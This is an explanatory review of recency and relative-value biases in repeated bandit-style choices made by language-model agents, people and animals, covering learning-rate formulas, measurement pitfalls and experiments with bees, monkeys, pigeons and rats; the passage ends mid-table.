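# Recency and relative-value biases in the repeated choices of language-model agents, people and animals

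## How repeated choices are studied in people, animals and language models

People and animals that learn by trial and error often find the option with the highest reward, but sometimes they settle on a less rewarding one. Language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots and AI agents, sometimes do the same. Psychologists, biologists and computer scientists study such choices with much the same experiment, in which the chooser faces a few options many times and has to learn from the rewards which is best.

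Solvi, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Bumblebees retrieve only the ordinal ranking of foraging options*, trained bumblebees on two pairs of coloured flowers. One pair held 45% and 30% sugar solutions, and the other held 15% and 10%. They then presented the 30% and 15% colours together for the first time, with no sugar in either. The bees chose the 15% colour more often, although its solution had been only half as strong.

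Two biases could produce a choice like this. Recency bias means giving the latest payoffs more weight than the task warrants, so that an option with a good recent payoff seems better than it is. Relative-value bias means preferring an option because its payoffs compared well with those of the options presented alongside it, even though its average payoff is lower. The bees' choice suggests relative-value bias, since the 15% flower had been the sweeter of its pair and the 30% flower the less sweet of its pair. Solvi and colleagues also varied which pair the bees met last. If every bee had trained last on the pair with the 15% flower, recency bias could have produced the same preference.

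### The task and its variants

Researchers call the repeated-choice task a bandit, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses the textbook version as its running example. A participant chooses 1,000 times between two machines, one that gives a point on 20% of plays and another that gives a point on 80%. The participant doesn't know either figure at the start.

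An option's expected value is its average payoff over its true payoff distribution, which here is 0.2 points for one option and 0.8 for the other. Researchers call it absolute value when they contrast it with relative value. The option that wins most often does not always have the higher expected value. In one task from *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), one option always pays 0, while the other pays 1 point nine times in ten and otherwise loses 10. The second option wins on most rounds, but its expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so the first option is better.

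Horowitz and Plonsky gave complete feedback, showing participants what both options had paid after each choice. Under partial feedback, participants see only the payoff of the option they chose. This difference matters for interpretation because partial feedback can keep a chooser with neither bias on a worse option. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, used five buttons, one paying out 60% of the time and the other four 40%. For comparison, they ran a simple program that tries each button once and then always presses the one with the best average so far. The program has neither bias, since it weighs all past payoffs equally and ignores which options appeared together. Yet in 48% of its simulated runs of 100 rounds, it never pressed the best button in the second half. One unlucky early press was enough to make the program abandon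 that button and miss the evidence that would have corrected its estimate. Trying options again to gather such evidence is called exploration, and complete feedback largely removes the need for it.

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) use a task that separates gathering information from scoring. Pressing a button only reveals a colour. Players score by naming, at the end, the one button with a bias towards red. On each round, the experimenters make up to three of the four buttons unavailable. This prevents players from always pressing a favourite, which helps distinguish choices that follow the evidence from persistence, the tendency to repeat a choice more often than its outcomes justify.

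Payoff distributions stay fixed in a stationary task but change in other tasks. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used one task of each kind. The changing task has four options whose average payoffs start at 20, 40, 60 and 80 and drift over 300 rounds. Each round moves every average slightly towards 50 and adds random noise. Before the noise, an average of 80 becomes 0.9836 × 80 + 0.0164 × 50, or about 79.5. Old payoffs become less informative about the current averages in such a task, so it is correct to give recent payoffs somewhat more weight.

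To study relative value, researchers usually split the experiment into a learning phase and a transfer test, as Solvi and colleagues did with the bees. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, used eight slot machines in four fixed pairs, with average payoffs rising from $15 to $36 in steps of $3. Players completed 20 learning rounds with complete feedback, then made 28 choices, one for every possible pairing of the eight machines. The test gave no feedback, so that players couldn't learn from it which machines paid more. One informative pairing was the $18 machine, the better of its original pair, against the $21 machine, the worse of its original pair. A player who remembers only which machine won each pair would choose the $18 machine, while one who remembers the payoffs would choose the $21 machine.

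### Two formulas for learning and choosing

Most analyses describe the chooser with two short formulas, both of which Wilson and Collins set out. The delta rule says how an estimate changes after a payoff:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (payoff received − old estimate)

The term in brackets is the surprise, meaning the payoff received minus the payoff expected, and the learning rate is the fraction of it that the chooser adds to its estimate. If a chooser expects 10 points, receives 20 and has a learning rate of 0.3, the new estimate is 10 + 0.3 × (20 − 10) = 13. At a learning rate of 1 the estimate becomes the last payoff, and at 0 it never changes. At rates between 0 and 1, the rule gives later payoffs more weight than earlier ones.

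The softmax rule turns estimates into choices. With two options, the probability of choosing the first is

1 / (1 + exp(−inverse temperature × difference between the two estimates))

The inverse temperature measures how reliably the chooser takes the option with the higher estimate. If the estimates are 13 and 10 and the inverse temperature is 0.5, the probability of taking the higher option is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%. With the same estimates, the probability is 50% at an inverse temperature of 0 and over 99% at 2. The inverse temperature also depends on the units of payoff. If payoffs are counted in cents instead of dollars, an inverse temperature a hundred times smaller describes the same behaviour, so values from different studies can rarely be compared directly.

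Researchers fit these formulas by searching for the learning rate and inverse temperature that best match the choices they observed. The fitted values depend on what other terms the formula includes. Zhang and colleagues include a bonus for options the chooser is unsure about and another for repeating the previous choice. Without the repetition bonus, a fit has to account for mere persistence in some other way, such as a very high inverse temperature. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, fitted the plain version to language models and suggest adding persistence to check whether their very high inverse temperatures are genuine. Zhang and colleagues treat fitted values as the nearest description of a model's choices in these terms, without assuming that the model thinks as people do, which seems the right way to read all such values.

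Some candidate rules need no estimates. The last-outcome rule chooses the option that paid more in the previous round, so it requires complete feedback. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats a choice after a gain and otherwise switches.

### How a language model plays

Training fixes a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and in these experiments the weights do not change. Whatever the model learns about the options therefore has to come from the outcome history, the record of past choices and payoffs in its prompt or conversation. An ordinary program runs the game. It writes the prompt, reads the model's answer, draws a payoff, adds the result to the record and asks again. A model in such a loop is a simple language-model agent: it acts repeatedly and receives the results of its actions. An invented prompt for the fourth round might read:

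> You are playing two machines, K and R, for 50 rounds. Earn as many points as you can.
> Round 1: you chose K and received 12 points. R would have given 8.
> Round 2: you chose R and received 9 points. K would have given 13.
> Round 3: you chose K and received 4 points. R would have given 10.
> Which machine do you choose in round 4? Answer with one letter.

K has averaged 9.7 points and R 9.0, so a player who compares averages chooses K, while one who follows the last-outcome rule chooses R. If the experimenter deletes the second sentence of each round, the feedback becomes partial and the visible averages become 8 for K and 9 for R, so the player who compares averages now chooses R. The last-outcome rule no longer gives an answer, because round 3 shows only the points from K.

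This prompt restates the full history every round, as Hayes and colleagues did. In a running conversation, the program adds only the newest result below the earlier messages, which include the model's own replies. Horowitz and Plonsky ran the same models both ways. In a task where one option never paid less than the other, Gemini 1.5 Flash took the better option in 96% of rounds with the history restated and in 67% in conversation, although it had the same information both times. The model's own replies may be part of the reason. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a test on six families of tasks in which researchers replayed finished conversations and edited only the model's earlier replies. The edits changed later performance on some tasks but not on others.

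Language models often choose better when given a summary table of each option's number of plays and average payoff. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' tests of models from 2023, exploration was good in only one set-up, which gave GPT-4 a summary, a hint to explore and room to reason in writing. When they replaced the summary with the raw list of plays, the share of runs that never chose the best button in the second half rose from 3% to 12%. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found a similar gain with a newer model, Qwen3-32B. Given meaningless option names and the full record, it forfeited 23% to 38% of the maximum reward it could have lost, compared with about 15% when given a summary instead of the record, though they ran each condition only ten times.

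A summary table of averages, however, omits the order of the payoffs, so a model given only that table cannot single out the latest payoff. Unless the table groups the options, it also omits which ones appeared together. How well a model plays from a summary table is therefore weak evidence about recency or relative-value bias.

### Answers, labels and listing order

Experimenters often require a one-letter answer, which is easy to collect and leaves no room for written reasoning. The model may still reason before it answers. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro produced more than 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning on each of 35 calls, even at its lowest reasoning setting.

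Models also sometimes return something other than a permitted letter, and researchers handle these invalid answers differently. Wang and colleagues score the round as a failure with no reward. Horowitz and Plonsky ask again and discard an agent after seven invalid answers in a row, while Hayes and colleagues drop the response from the analysis.

Sampling temperature is a setting on the model's output, separate from the inverse temperature that researchers fit to choices. At 0 the model returns its most probable next token, and raising the temperature makes less probable tokens more likely. Horowitz and Plonsky found very little difference between temperatures of 0.2, 1 and 2. Part of the reason is probably that going from 1 to 2 replaces the odds between two letters with their square root, so a model that favours one letter by 10,000 to 1 still favours it by 100 to 1.

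Wang and colleagues found one large effect. Under their loosest sampling settings, Gemini 2.5 fell from 74 rewards per 100 rounds to 50, which they attribute to invalid answers in around 2% of cases. But those answers can directly account for only about two of the 24 lost rewards. Most of the fall must have come from valid but worse choices, and the model's share of choices for the better option dropped from 98% to 65%.

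Option names can matter more than payoffs. Austin and colleagues gave three options average payoffs of 75, 50 and 25 and changed only the labels. In a clothing recommendation task, OLMo-3.1 32B forfeited none of the reward it could lose when the label suggesting the highest reward was on the best option, and all of it when that label was on the worst. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was much steadier, forfeiting 15% in the first case and 22% in the second. Researchers usually guard against this effect by using names that mean little and reassigning them. Austin and colleagues include random six-character strings as a control, and Hayes and colleagues reassign the letters A to H for each run.

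Listing order may also affect choices. The models that Wang and colleagues tested almost always began with planet X, which the instructions mentioned before planet Y. X was also the better planet whenever the two differed, so starting with it gave the models an early advantage in those cases. Because X was always listed first, the design cannot show whether the models preferred the first option or the letter X. Horowitz and Plonsky, who noticed that the GPT models tended to favour the first option, counterbalanced the order across agents, and Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, shuffled the decks in a four-deck card game.

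*BayesBench* (2026) gives a more exact method for single questions. Each question is asked once for each rotation of the list, so that every option occupies every position, and the answers are averaged. With four options this takes four calls, compared with 24 for every possible order. The effect of position cancels exactly if each position adds a fixed amount to an option's probability. Position effects are harder to remove from a repeated-choice task. Under partial feedback, the first choice determines what feedback the model receives, so varying the order balances the average over many runs, but each run keeps the effects of its own first choice.

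### Players without a written record

People and animals do these tasks from memory. In Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment, 110 people saw two buttons and a line of feedback after each choice, and they took 4.6 minutes on average to complete 100 rounds. The models received matching instructions and feedback, but every earlier result remained in their input. In the four-option task that Zhang and colleagues used, people chose among coloured buttons while the models read a structured list of all past rounds. Zhang and colleagues defend this difference by arguing that both receive the same information, each in a suitable form. That is true of each payoff as it arrives, but a person choosing in round 200 can use only what they remember of the earlier rounds.

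Solvi and colleagues trained bees on one flower at a time, with an hour between flowers, and the bees later showed no preference for the sweeter one.

People and models can show the same pattern for different reasons. A person who leans on recent payoffs may have forgotten the older ones, whereas a model with the full list in its prompt still has them, even if it makes little use of them. The tasks often differ too. Hayes and colleagues adapted theirs from an experiment on people, but they cut the number of rounds to keep the prompts short and narrowed the spread of payoffs so that a few samples would be enough. Forty runs of one model also aren't equivalent to 40 people, because every run uses the same learner with different chance outcomes. Close agreement among those runs is therefore poor evidence of how another model would choose, or how the same model would choose under another prompt.

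## What it means to favour recent rewards, and when it is a mistake

The exact weight that the delta rule gives to each past payoff becomes visible when one writes the rule out over successive rounds, as Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues do in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2026). Let a stand for the learning rate. Rearranging the rule gives

new estimate = a × latest payoff + (1 − a) × old estimate

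The old estimate came from the same rule one payoff earlier. Substituting for it gives

new estimate = a × latest payoff + a(1 − a) × previous payoff + (1 − a)² × estimate before that

Each further substitution brings out one older payoff and adds another factor of 1 − a. If the latest payoff counts as 0 rounds old, a payoff that is k rounds old therefore has the weight

a(1 − a)^k

At a learning rate of 0.5, the most recent payoffs have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the last three carry 87.5% of the total weight. At a rate of 0.1, the weights start at 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, and a payoff takes about seven rounds to lose half its weight. Under partial feedback, the basic rule updates only the chosen option's estimate, so a payoff loses weight only when the player chooses that option again. In the version that Zhu and colleagues fit, the estimates of unchosen options fade towards zero, so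 a payoff loses weight every round.

A plain average of n payoffs gives each payoff a weight of 1/n, regardless of its age. The same average can be computed with a delta rule, which moves the estimate toward each new payoff by a fraction of the difference between them. This fraction, the learning rate, is 1/10 for the tenth payoff and 1/100 for the hundredth. A delta rule therefore favours recent payoffs if its learning rate stays constant, but not if the rate shrinks in this way.

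Suppose option A has paid 10 for a long time and then pays 2, while option B has long paid 4 and then pays 8, and the player sees both payoffs. If the learning rate is a, the estimate for A becomes 10 + a(2 − 10) = 10 − 8a, and the estimate for B becomes 4 + a(8 − 4) = 4 + 4a. The two estimates are equal at a = 0.5. At 0.6 the player prefers B, by 6.4 to 5.2, and at 0.3 the player still prefers A, by 7.6 to 5.2. If the new payoffs continue, a player with a rate of 0.3 switches to B after the second round, by 6.04 to 5.92, and a player with a rate of 0.1 switches after the seventh. A plain average over 20 rounds, 19 of them at the old payoffs, still favours A, by 9.6 to 4.2.

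The switch to B may or may not be a mistake, depending on whether the machines have changed. If they haven't, and 2 and 8 were chance results, the player should have stayed with A. If they have, the fast learner is right and the plain average will be wrong for a long time.

### When later payoffs deserve more weight

When the probabilities of an option's payoffs never change, the best weight on a new outcome shrinks towards zero as outcomes accumulate. *Bias or Optimality?* (Godara, 2025) derives this result for options that pay either 1 or 0. The learner initially treats every possible chance of winning as equally likely, then updates using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Its estimate for an option is (wins + 1) / (observed payoffs + 2). After t payoffs, the next one moves the estimate by 1/(t + 3) of the gap between the estimate and the new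 payoff. That fraction is a third for the first payoff, a twelfth for the tenth and 1/102 for the hundredth. The order of the payoffs has no effect because the formula uses only the two counts. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) derives the same sequence of rates for a task in which the winning chances of two buttons always add up to 1.

A constant learning rate discards information in such a task. After a long run, the estimate is about as reliable as a plain average of 19 payoffs if the rate is 0.1, and of only three if the rate is 0.5.

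Drifting payoffs need a different calculation. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, start from the Kalman filter, a method that gives the best possible estimates when an average wanders randomly and each payoff adds its own random noise. The filter keeps track of its uncertainty, meaning the variance of its belief about the current average. On each round it computes

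learning rate = (uncertainty + drift variance) / (uncertainty + drift variance + noise variance)

new uncertainty = (1 − learning rate) × (uncertainty + drift variance)

Drift variance measures how far the average payoff tends to move between rounds, and noise variance measures how far single payoffs scatter around that average. More drift raises the learning rate because old payoffs go out of date, while more noise lowers it because each payoff carries less information about the average.

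With a drift variance of 1, a noise variance of 4 and an initial uncertainty of 100, a learner's first six learning rates are 0.96, 0.55, 0.44, 0.41, 0.40 and 0.39. The rate then stays at 0.39 because the uncertainty has settled at 1.56, where each new payoff removes as much uncertainty as the next round of drift adds. This steady rate is the Kalman gain for the task, and it gives a payoff five rounds old about 8% of the weight of the latest one. With a drift variance of 0, the uncertainty and the learning rate both keep falling towards zero, as in Godara's case. Only the ratios among the variances matter, as *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* notes, so a drift variance of 10 and a noise variance of 40 would also lead to a rate of 0.39.

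The best weight on the latest payoff can be large, as in the four-option task that Zhang and colleagues used to compare language models with people from an earlier experiment. They state a noise variance of 4 and a drift variance of 2.8. With these values and the slight pull of every average towards 50, the filter gives a steady learning rate of about 0.55 for an option seen on every round, which is high enough to prefer B in the example above. The rate should be even higher when the player returns to a neglected option, because its average has had more time to drift. With a drift variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, a gap of ten rounds between two payoffs raises the best rate for the second from 0.39 to 0.74.

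So a learning rate of 0.5 is too high in one task and slightly too low in another, and we can call it a bias only if we state the task and what the player knew. Piray and Daw point out that drift and noise both make payoffs harder to predict but call for opposite adjustments to the learning rate. A learner that mistakes noise for drift will give recent payoffs too much weight, even if its reasoning is otherwise correct. Drift makes neighbouring payoffs resemble one another and noise weakens the resemblance, which can help a learner tell them apart, but only after many rounds.

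Horowitz and Plonsky told their participants nothing about the payoff distributions, which stayed fixed. A participant who suspected change could reasonably have given recent rounds some extra weight, especially early on, but that suspicion would not justify following only the last outcome for 100 rounds. A learning rate of 0.9 is right only when the drift variance is about eight times the noise variance. In such a task, payoffs would wander instead of jumping back and forth between the same two values.

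### Other rules that produce similar choices

A player who abandons an option after a poor payoff may be weighting recent payoffs heavily, but several other rules can lead to the same choice. The last-outcome rule is the extreme case of recency weighting, with a learning rate of 1 for both options and no random choices. Win-stay, lose-shift also depends only on the last round, but it ignores the payoff of the option not chosen, so the player keeps an option that brought a gain even if the other one paid more. *Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning Explains Human Choice Patterns in Decision-making Under Risk* uses a looser version with separate probabilities for staying after a win and shifting after a loss, so it can also describe players who follow only half of the rule.

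Persistence depends on past choices instead of past payoffs. Wilson and Collins model it by applying the delta rule to choices. A running score for each option moves towards 1 when the player chooses it and towards 0 otherwise, and a higher score makes the player more likely to choose that option next time. Recent choices count most in this score, so persistence has its own recency weighting, which payoffs cannot affect.

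Learning more from good payoffs than from bad ones can also make a learner repeat its choices, so *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (2024) separates this effect from persistence. The learner has a lower learning rate for payoffs below its estimate than for payoffs above it, so a disappointing payoff lowers its estimate of a favourite only a little. With complete feedback, where the learner also sees the payoff of the option it rejected, researchers look for a related pattern called confirmation bias. The learner gives more weight to good payoffs from the option it chose and to bad payoffs from the one it rejected. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* describes how such a learner can develop a favourite between two equally good options. Relative-value bias differs from all of these because it concerns what a payoff was compared with, not when it arrived.

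An invented game of five rounds separates the rules. The player sees both payoffs each time.

| Round | K pays | R pays | Player chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | K |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | K |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | K |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | R |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | K |

Given everything up to that point, the rules predict these choices for rounds 4, 5 and 6:

| Rule | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | K | K | R |
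| Recency weighting, learning rate 0.5 | R | R | R |
| Last-outcome rule | R | K | R |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | R | R | K |
| Persistence, repeating the last choice | K | R | K |
| Unequal learning, 0.5 for good news and 0.1 for bad | K | K | K |

The estimates start at the first payoffs, 8 for K and 4 for R. After round 3, the plain average is still higher for K, at 5.3 to R's 5. Recency weighting lowers K to 4 and raises R to 5.5. The unequal learner also raises R to 5.5, but the zero lowers its estimate of K only to 7.2. Each row of predictions is different, and the player's actual choices in rounds 4 and 5, R and then K, fit only the last-outcome rule. Real players choose partly at random, so an experimenter would need many such sequences before concluding that a player follows that rule.

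### Measuring the weight of past payoffs

The most direct measure is a regression, a statistical fit that estimates how strongly each past round influences the next choice. *Neural Signals Related to Outcome Evaluation Are Stronger in CA1 than CA3*, an animal study that follows a method of Lau and Glimcher, models the logarithm of the odds of choosing left over right as a weighted sum of the rewards and choices of the last ten rounds, with a separate weight for each reward and each choice, plus a constant for any general preference for one side. Recency weighting appears as reward weights that shrink with age, and persistence as positive choice weights. With rewards of 1 or 0 and partial feedback, win-stay, lose-shift gives the latest reward a positive weight, the latest choice a negative weight half that size, and everything older a weight of zero. The reward term is zero after a loss, so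 the negative choice weight favours switching, while after a win the larger reward weight outweighs it and favours staying.

This regression makes no assumption about how the weights change with age, but it has 21 numbers to fit, too many to estimate precisely from a short game. As a compromise, Zhu and colleagues require only that the weights decline with age, not that they follow a(1 − a)^k. That suits a learner already known to favour recent payoffs, but it cannot reveal one that gives most weight to the earliest rounds. In short games, even a plain average gives the latest payoff a large weight while there are few others, so pooling early and late rounds in one regression can make plain averaging look like recency weighting. If a language model follows one rule without exception, the best-fitting weights become infinitely large, so the regression identifies the rule but gives no meaningful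 size for its weights.

Horowitz and Plonsky used a simpler measure, the share of each player's choices that agree with a given rule. The rules were the last-outcome rule, choosing the option with the better average so far, and win-stay, lose-shift. The measure's usefulness depends on the task. In one of their tasks, the first option pays 6 when the second pays 0, and 0 when the second pays 9, so a positive payoff always means that the chosen option beat the other. The last-outcome rule and win-stay, lose-shift therefore always predict the same choice, and each language model agreed equally often with both.

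A player can also agree often with the last-outcome rule while ignoring outcomes. In the task where one option always pays 0 and the other pays 1 nine times in ten, the rule picks the second option after about 90% of rounds, so a player who always chose that option would score about 90% agreement. Raw agreement is therefore informative only when compared with the score of such a player, or when measured on the rounds that follow the rare loss.

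Because a fitted learning rate summarises a whole game in one number, it can also reflect behaviour that the formula leaves out. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, simulated players who learned equally from good and bad news, at a rate of 0.5, but tended to repeat their choices. When they fitted a formula with unequal learning rates and no persistence term, the estimated rates were higher for outcomes that supported the player's choice than for outcomes that spoke against it, although no such difference existed. The reverse error also occurred when the simulated players learned unequally and did not persist. Fitting a formula with a persistence term but equal learning rates then produced apparent persistence. A formula that allowed both effects gave the correct result in each case. In their experiment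 with 143 people in each feedback condition, the apparent inequality disappeared when the persistence term included several past choices, but not when it included only the last one.

Over a whole game, a preference for a label or position also looks like persistence. Ho and colleagues found that a language model strongly favoured certain decks in the first round, before any feedback, and that shuffling the decks reduced this preference without removing it. Wilson and Collins simulated learners with a side preference and found that the learning rate and inverse temperature became much harder to recover when the fitted formula left the preference out.

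A learning rate that changes during the game is harder to notice. Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, simulated learners that sped up after surprises and slowed down in quiet periods, then fitted a constant rate. The fitted rate was higher than the learners' typical rate because the short bursts of fast learning influenced the fit more than the long quiet periods. The fitted inverse temperature was too low, which made the learners seem more random than they were. Standard tests of fit did not reveal the problem. The same problem arises with a player who simply averages fixed payoffs. Such a player's learning rate falls over time, so all payoffs get equal weight, but any constant rate fitted to the player will be above zero, which implies recency weighting.

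Godara showed that a falling learning rate can also imitate unequal learning. He simulated players who updated exactly by Bayes' rule, and when he fitted the usual formula with constant rates to their choices, they appeared to have both a bias towards good news and a confirmation bias. He explained that falling learning rates and unequal ones both make players switch less often. In *Learning From Success or Failure?*, people's apparent bias towards good news remained after a control for repeated choices but vanished when the learning rates could change over time. However, the simpler formula fitted 55 participants better and the time-varying one fitted 54 better, so the data do not settle which is right. Cecchi and Palminteri replied to Godara that genuine biases remained in six datasets after they allowed for falling rates. Godara (2026), in *Reply to Cecchi and Palminteri*, objected that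 they had applied a rule for fixed payoffs to games in which the payoffs reversed. He also reported that people's fitted values barely carried over from one type of game to another. Their reliability scores were between −0.04 and 0.13, and anything below 0.4 counts as poor. Even if the confirmation bias is real, such low scores are a reason not to treat a learning rate from one task as a lasting trait of the player.

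Early in a game, a small learning rate with a high inverse temperature also produces nearly the same choices as a large learning rate with a low inverse temperature. *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* reports a trade-off between the two parameters so strong that the researchers fixed the learning rate at 0.06, then repeated the analysis with other values to check that their conclusions held.

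Better fit alone does not solve these problems. Wilson and Collins recount a simulation in which a learner that responded to rewards chose between options whose payoffs swapped partway through. A pure persistence formula fitted its choices better than win-stay, lose-shift did, because the learner often repeated itself. But when the researchers used the fitted persistence formula to simulate new choices, it could not adapt to the swap. Simulating choices from a fitted formula is therefore a useful check. Nassar and Gold instead recommend asking players to predict the next payoff. The change in the prediction divided by the last prediction error then gives the learning rate for that round, without any fitting.

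Language models allow another test, because their memory of the game is a text that the experimenter can edit. The experimenter reorders the past payoffs in that text and asks for the next choice. If the model has been told that payoffs do not drift over time, the order should make no difference, and a changed choice is evidence of bias. If payoffs do drift, the best choice depends on the order, so the test measures how much weight the model gives to recent rewards but not whether that weight is a mistake.

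Reordering past rounds can confuse recency with persistence or with position in the text. Moving a whole round to the end also changes which choice came last, so a model that tends to repeat its last choice may follow the moved choice instead of the moved payoff. With complete feedback, the experimenter can avoid this by moving only the payoffs and leaving the choices in place. Position in the text is harder to rule out. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), researchers trained small programs to read an opponent's past moves from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B in the fifteenth round of repeated games. The programs recovered the first and last moves most easily and the middle ones least easily. This suggests that a payoff moved from the middle to the end may gain influence from its place in the prompt, although easy recovery does not prove that the model uses a move.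 Numbering the rounds and listing the newest first would separate recency from position. A model that favours recent payoffs should then follow the top of the list, while one that favours the end of the prompt should follow the oldest round.

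## How people and animals use recent rewards

Experimenters study how past rewards affect the choices of people and animals by changing the rewards partway through an experiment, imposing a delay, or waiting for a rare payoff and watching the next few choices. They use these methods because they cannot edit a person's or an animal's memory.

Monkeys' choices roughly follow the running average of rewards that the delta rule describes. When the reward rates of two options change without warning, monkeys shift towards the option that has recently given more reward, and a formula that gradually discounts older rewards predicts much of the shift. However, in *Dynamic Response-by-Response Models of Matching Behavior in Rhesus Monkeys*, Lau and Glimcher needed both past rewards and past choices to explain how monkeys behaved when rewards were steady, how they adjusted to a change, and how one response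 followed another.

### People and macaques on the same task

In *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior*, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave 32 people and three macaques a task in which one option was always rewarded and the other never was, until the two swapped without notice. A single missing reward means that a swap has happened, so win-stay, lose-shift is the best possible strategy. People switched after 96% of unrewarded choices and macaques after 71%. People typically made only one error at each swap, while the macaques took several rounds to adjust. A strict win-stay, lose-shift rule best fit the people's choices, and a version of the delta rule best fit the macaques'.

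The people rightly put more weight on the latest outcome than the macaques did. A lack of information does not fully explain the macaques' slowness. A program trained on scans of their brain activity identified the best next action 86% of the time, compared with 63% expected by chance, and at most points around a swap it was more accurate than the animals' own choices. Because there were only three macaques, the size of the difference between the species is uncertain.

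When Sang and colleagues made the rewards less reliable, people stopped following the strict rule. In this second task, which 37 people played, the better option paid 75% of the time and the other 25%, so a missing reward could be bad luck. Among strategies that switch after a fixed number of missing rewards in a row, the best switches after two. It chose the better option on 73.9% of rounds, compared with 71.6% for people. The strategy did better than people just before a swap, but worse two rounds after it. This would be expected if people sometimes switched after a single missing reward, which is too early if no swap has happened but helps after one. The formula that best described people's choices was now the version of the delta rule that had described the macaques.

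### Preferences that return after a delay

A pigeon's preference between two options can change during a break without rewards, which should not happen if the preference comes from one running average per option. In Mazur's *Development of preference and spontaneous recovery in choice behavior*, pigeons pecked two keys that delivered food at unpredictable intervals. The keys were equally good for several daily sessions, and then one became richer. Within each 30-minute session the birds moved towards the richer key, but by the start of the next day's they had partly gone back to their old preference. Researchers call this spontaneous recovery, a term borrowed from Pavlov's work on conditioned responses that disappear during training and come back after a rest.

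*How do animals weigh conflicting information about reward sources over time?* (Van Allsburg and Shahan, 2024) reviews experiments by Devenport and Devenport on wild golden-mantled ground squirrels and least chipmunks. In one experiment, the researchers stocked a feeding stand with sunflower seeds and then stocked a second stand for equally long. Animals tested soon afterwards went only to the stand that had held food most recently, but after a longer delay they divided their choices about evenly between the two. In another experiment, the food moved between the stands more often. After a delay, the animals chose the stand that had been richer on average, even though the other had held food more recently. They never tried a third stand that had always been empty, so the delay had not made them explore at random. Experiments with dogs and horses gave similar results.

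A small invented example shows why one running average cannot produce this. An animal visits two feeders at one-hour intervals. Feeder A holds one seed on the first two visits and none on the third, while feeder B is empty twice and then holds one seed. With a learning rate of 0.6 and estimates that start at zero, the estimate for A goes from 0.6 to 0.84 and then down to 0.34, and the estimate for B ends at 0.6. Studies of this kind usually assume that animals divide their choices in proportion to the estimates, a regularity called the matching law. The share of choices for A is then

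0.34 / (0.34 + 0.60) = 36%

During a break there are no new payoffs, so the share stays at 36%. If both estimates fade with time, they shrink by the same factor, so the share still doesn't change. Under the softmax rule, fading estimates would bring the choices closer to 50% but could not restore a preference for A.

Devenport and Devenport proposed a different calculation, the temporal weighting rule. The animal remembers each visit separately, weights it by 1 divided by its age, and scales the weights to add up to 1. Half an hour after the last visit, the three visits are 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 hours old, with weights in the ratio 0.4 to 0.67 to 2. Feeder A gets (0.4 + 0.67) / 3.07, or 35% of the choices, almost the same as under the running average. Ten hours after the last visit, the ages are 12, 11 and 10 hours and the weights are nearly equal, so A's share rises to 64%. With more time, it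 approaches 67%, the share a plain average of all three visits would give.

Returning to an older preference after a delay can be sensible. Finding a feeder stocked this morning is good evidence that it will be stocked this afternoon, but the long-run average may be a better guide to next week if conditions fluctuate around a stable average. If conditions drift with no tendency to return to an average, as in the simplest use of the Kalman filter, a delay should make the animal less certain of its estimates without changing which one is higher.

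Mazur (1996), in *Past experience, recency, and spontaneous recovery in choice behavior*, tested the role of time more directly. One key delivered 50% of the food for several sessions, then 70% or 90% for one to three sessions, then 50% again. Early in the sessions after a change, the birds often went back towards their earlier division of pecks, which made their choices more even or more lopsided depending on what had come before. Forgetting alone would not explain the shifts towards more lopsided choices, because it would make choices more even. Three days of rest before a change slightly reduced the return to the earlier division. The temporal weighting rule predicts this, because the rest makes the old sessions older relative to the new ones.

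### Longer delays in rats

The evidence is weaker for delays of weeks. Van Allsburg and Shahan trained rats to press two levers, with lever A delivering nine times as many food pellets as lever B. After 18 days, they reversed the rewards for seven days. By the end, 13% of the rats' presses were on A. A day later, in a test without food, the figure was 20%, and after 25 days it was 37%. A second group had 14 days with the original rewards and two with the reversed rewards. Its share of presses on A rose from 29% after one day to 53% after 16 days.

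Each of those rats took both tests, so the first could have influenced the second. The researchers therefore gave 40 more rats the 14-day and two-day schedule and tested separate groups after different delays. Van Allsburg and Shahan (2025), in *Further examining how animals weigh conflicting information about reward sources over time*, then repeated the procedure with three other reward histories. The table gives the share of presses on lever A in all four experiments:

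| Rewards for A and B during training | After 1 day | 3 days | 8 days | 32 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days at 9 to 1, then 2 days at 1 to 9 | 34% | 36% | 36% | 49% |
| 14 days at 9 to 1 | 90% | 92% | 87% | 90% |
| 7 days at 9 to 1, 2 days at 1 to 9, 7 days at 9 to 1 | 88% | 86% | 87% | 88% |
| 14 days at 9 to 1, then 2 days at 1 to 1 | 70% | 72% | 69% | 72% |

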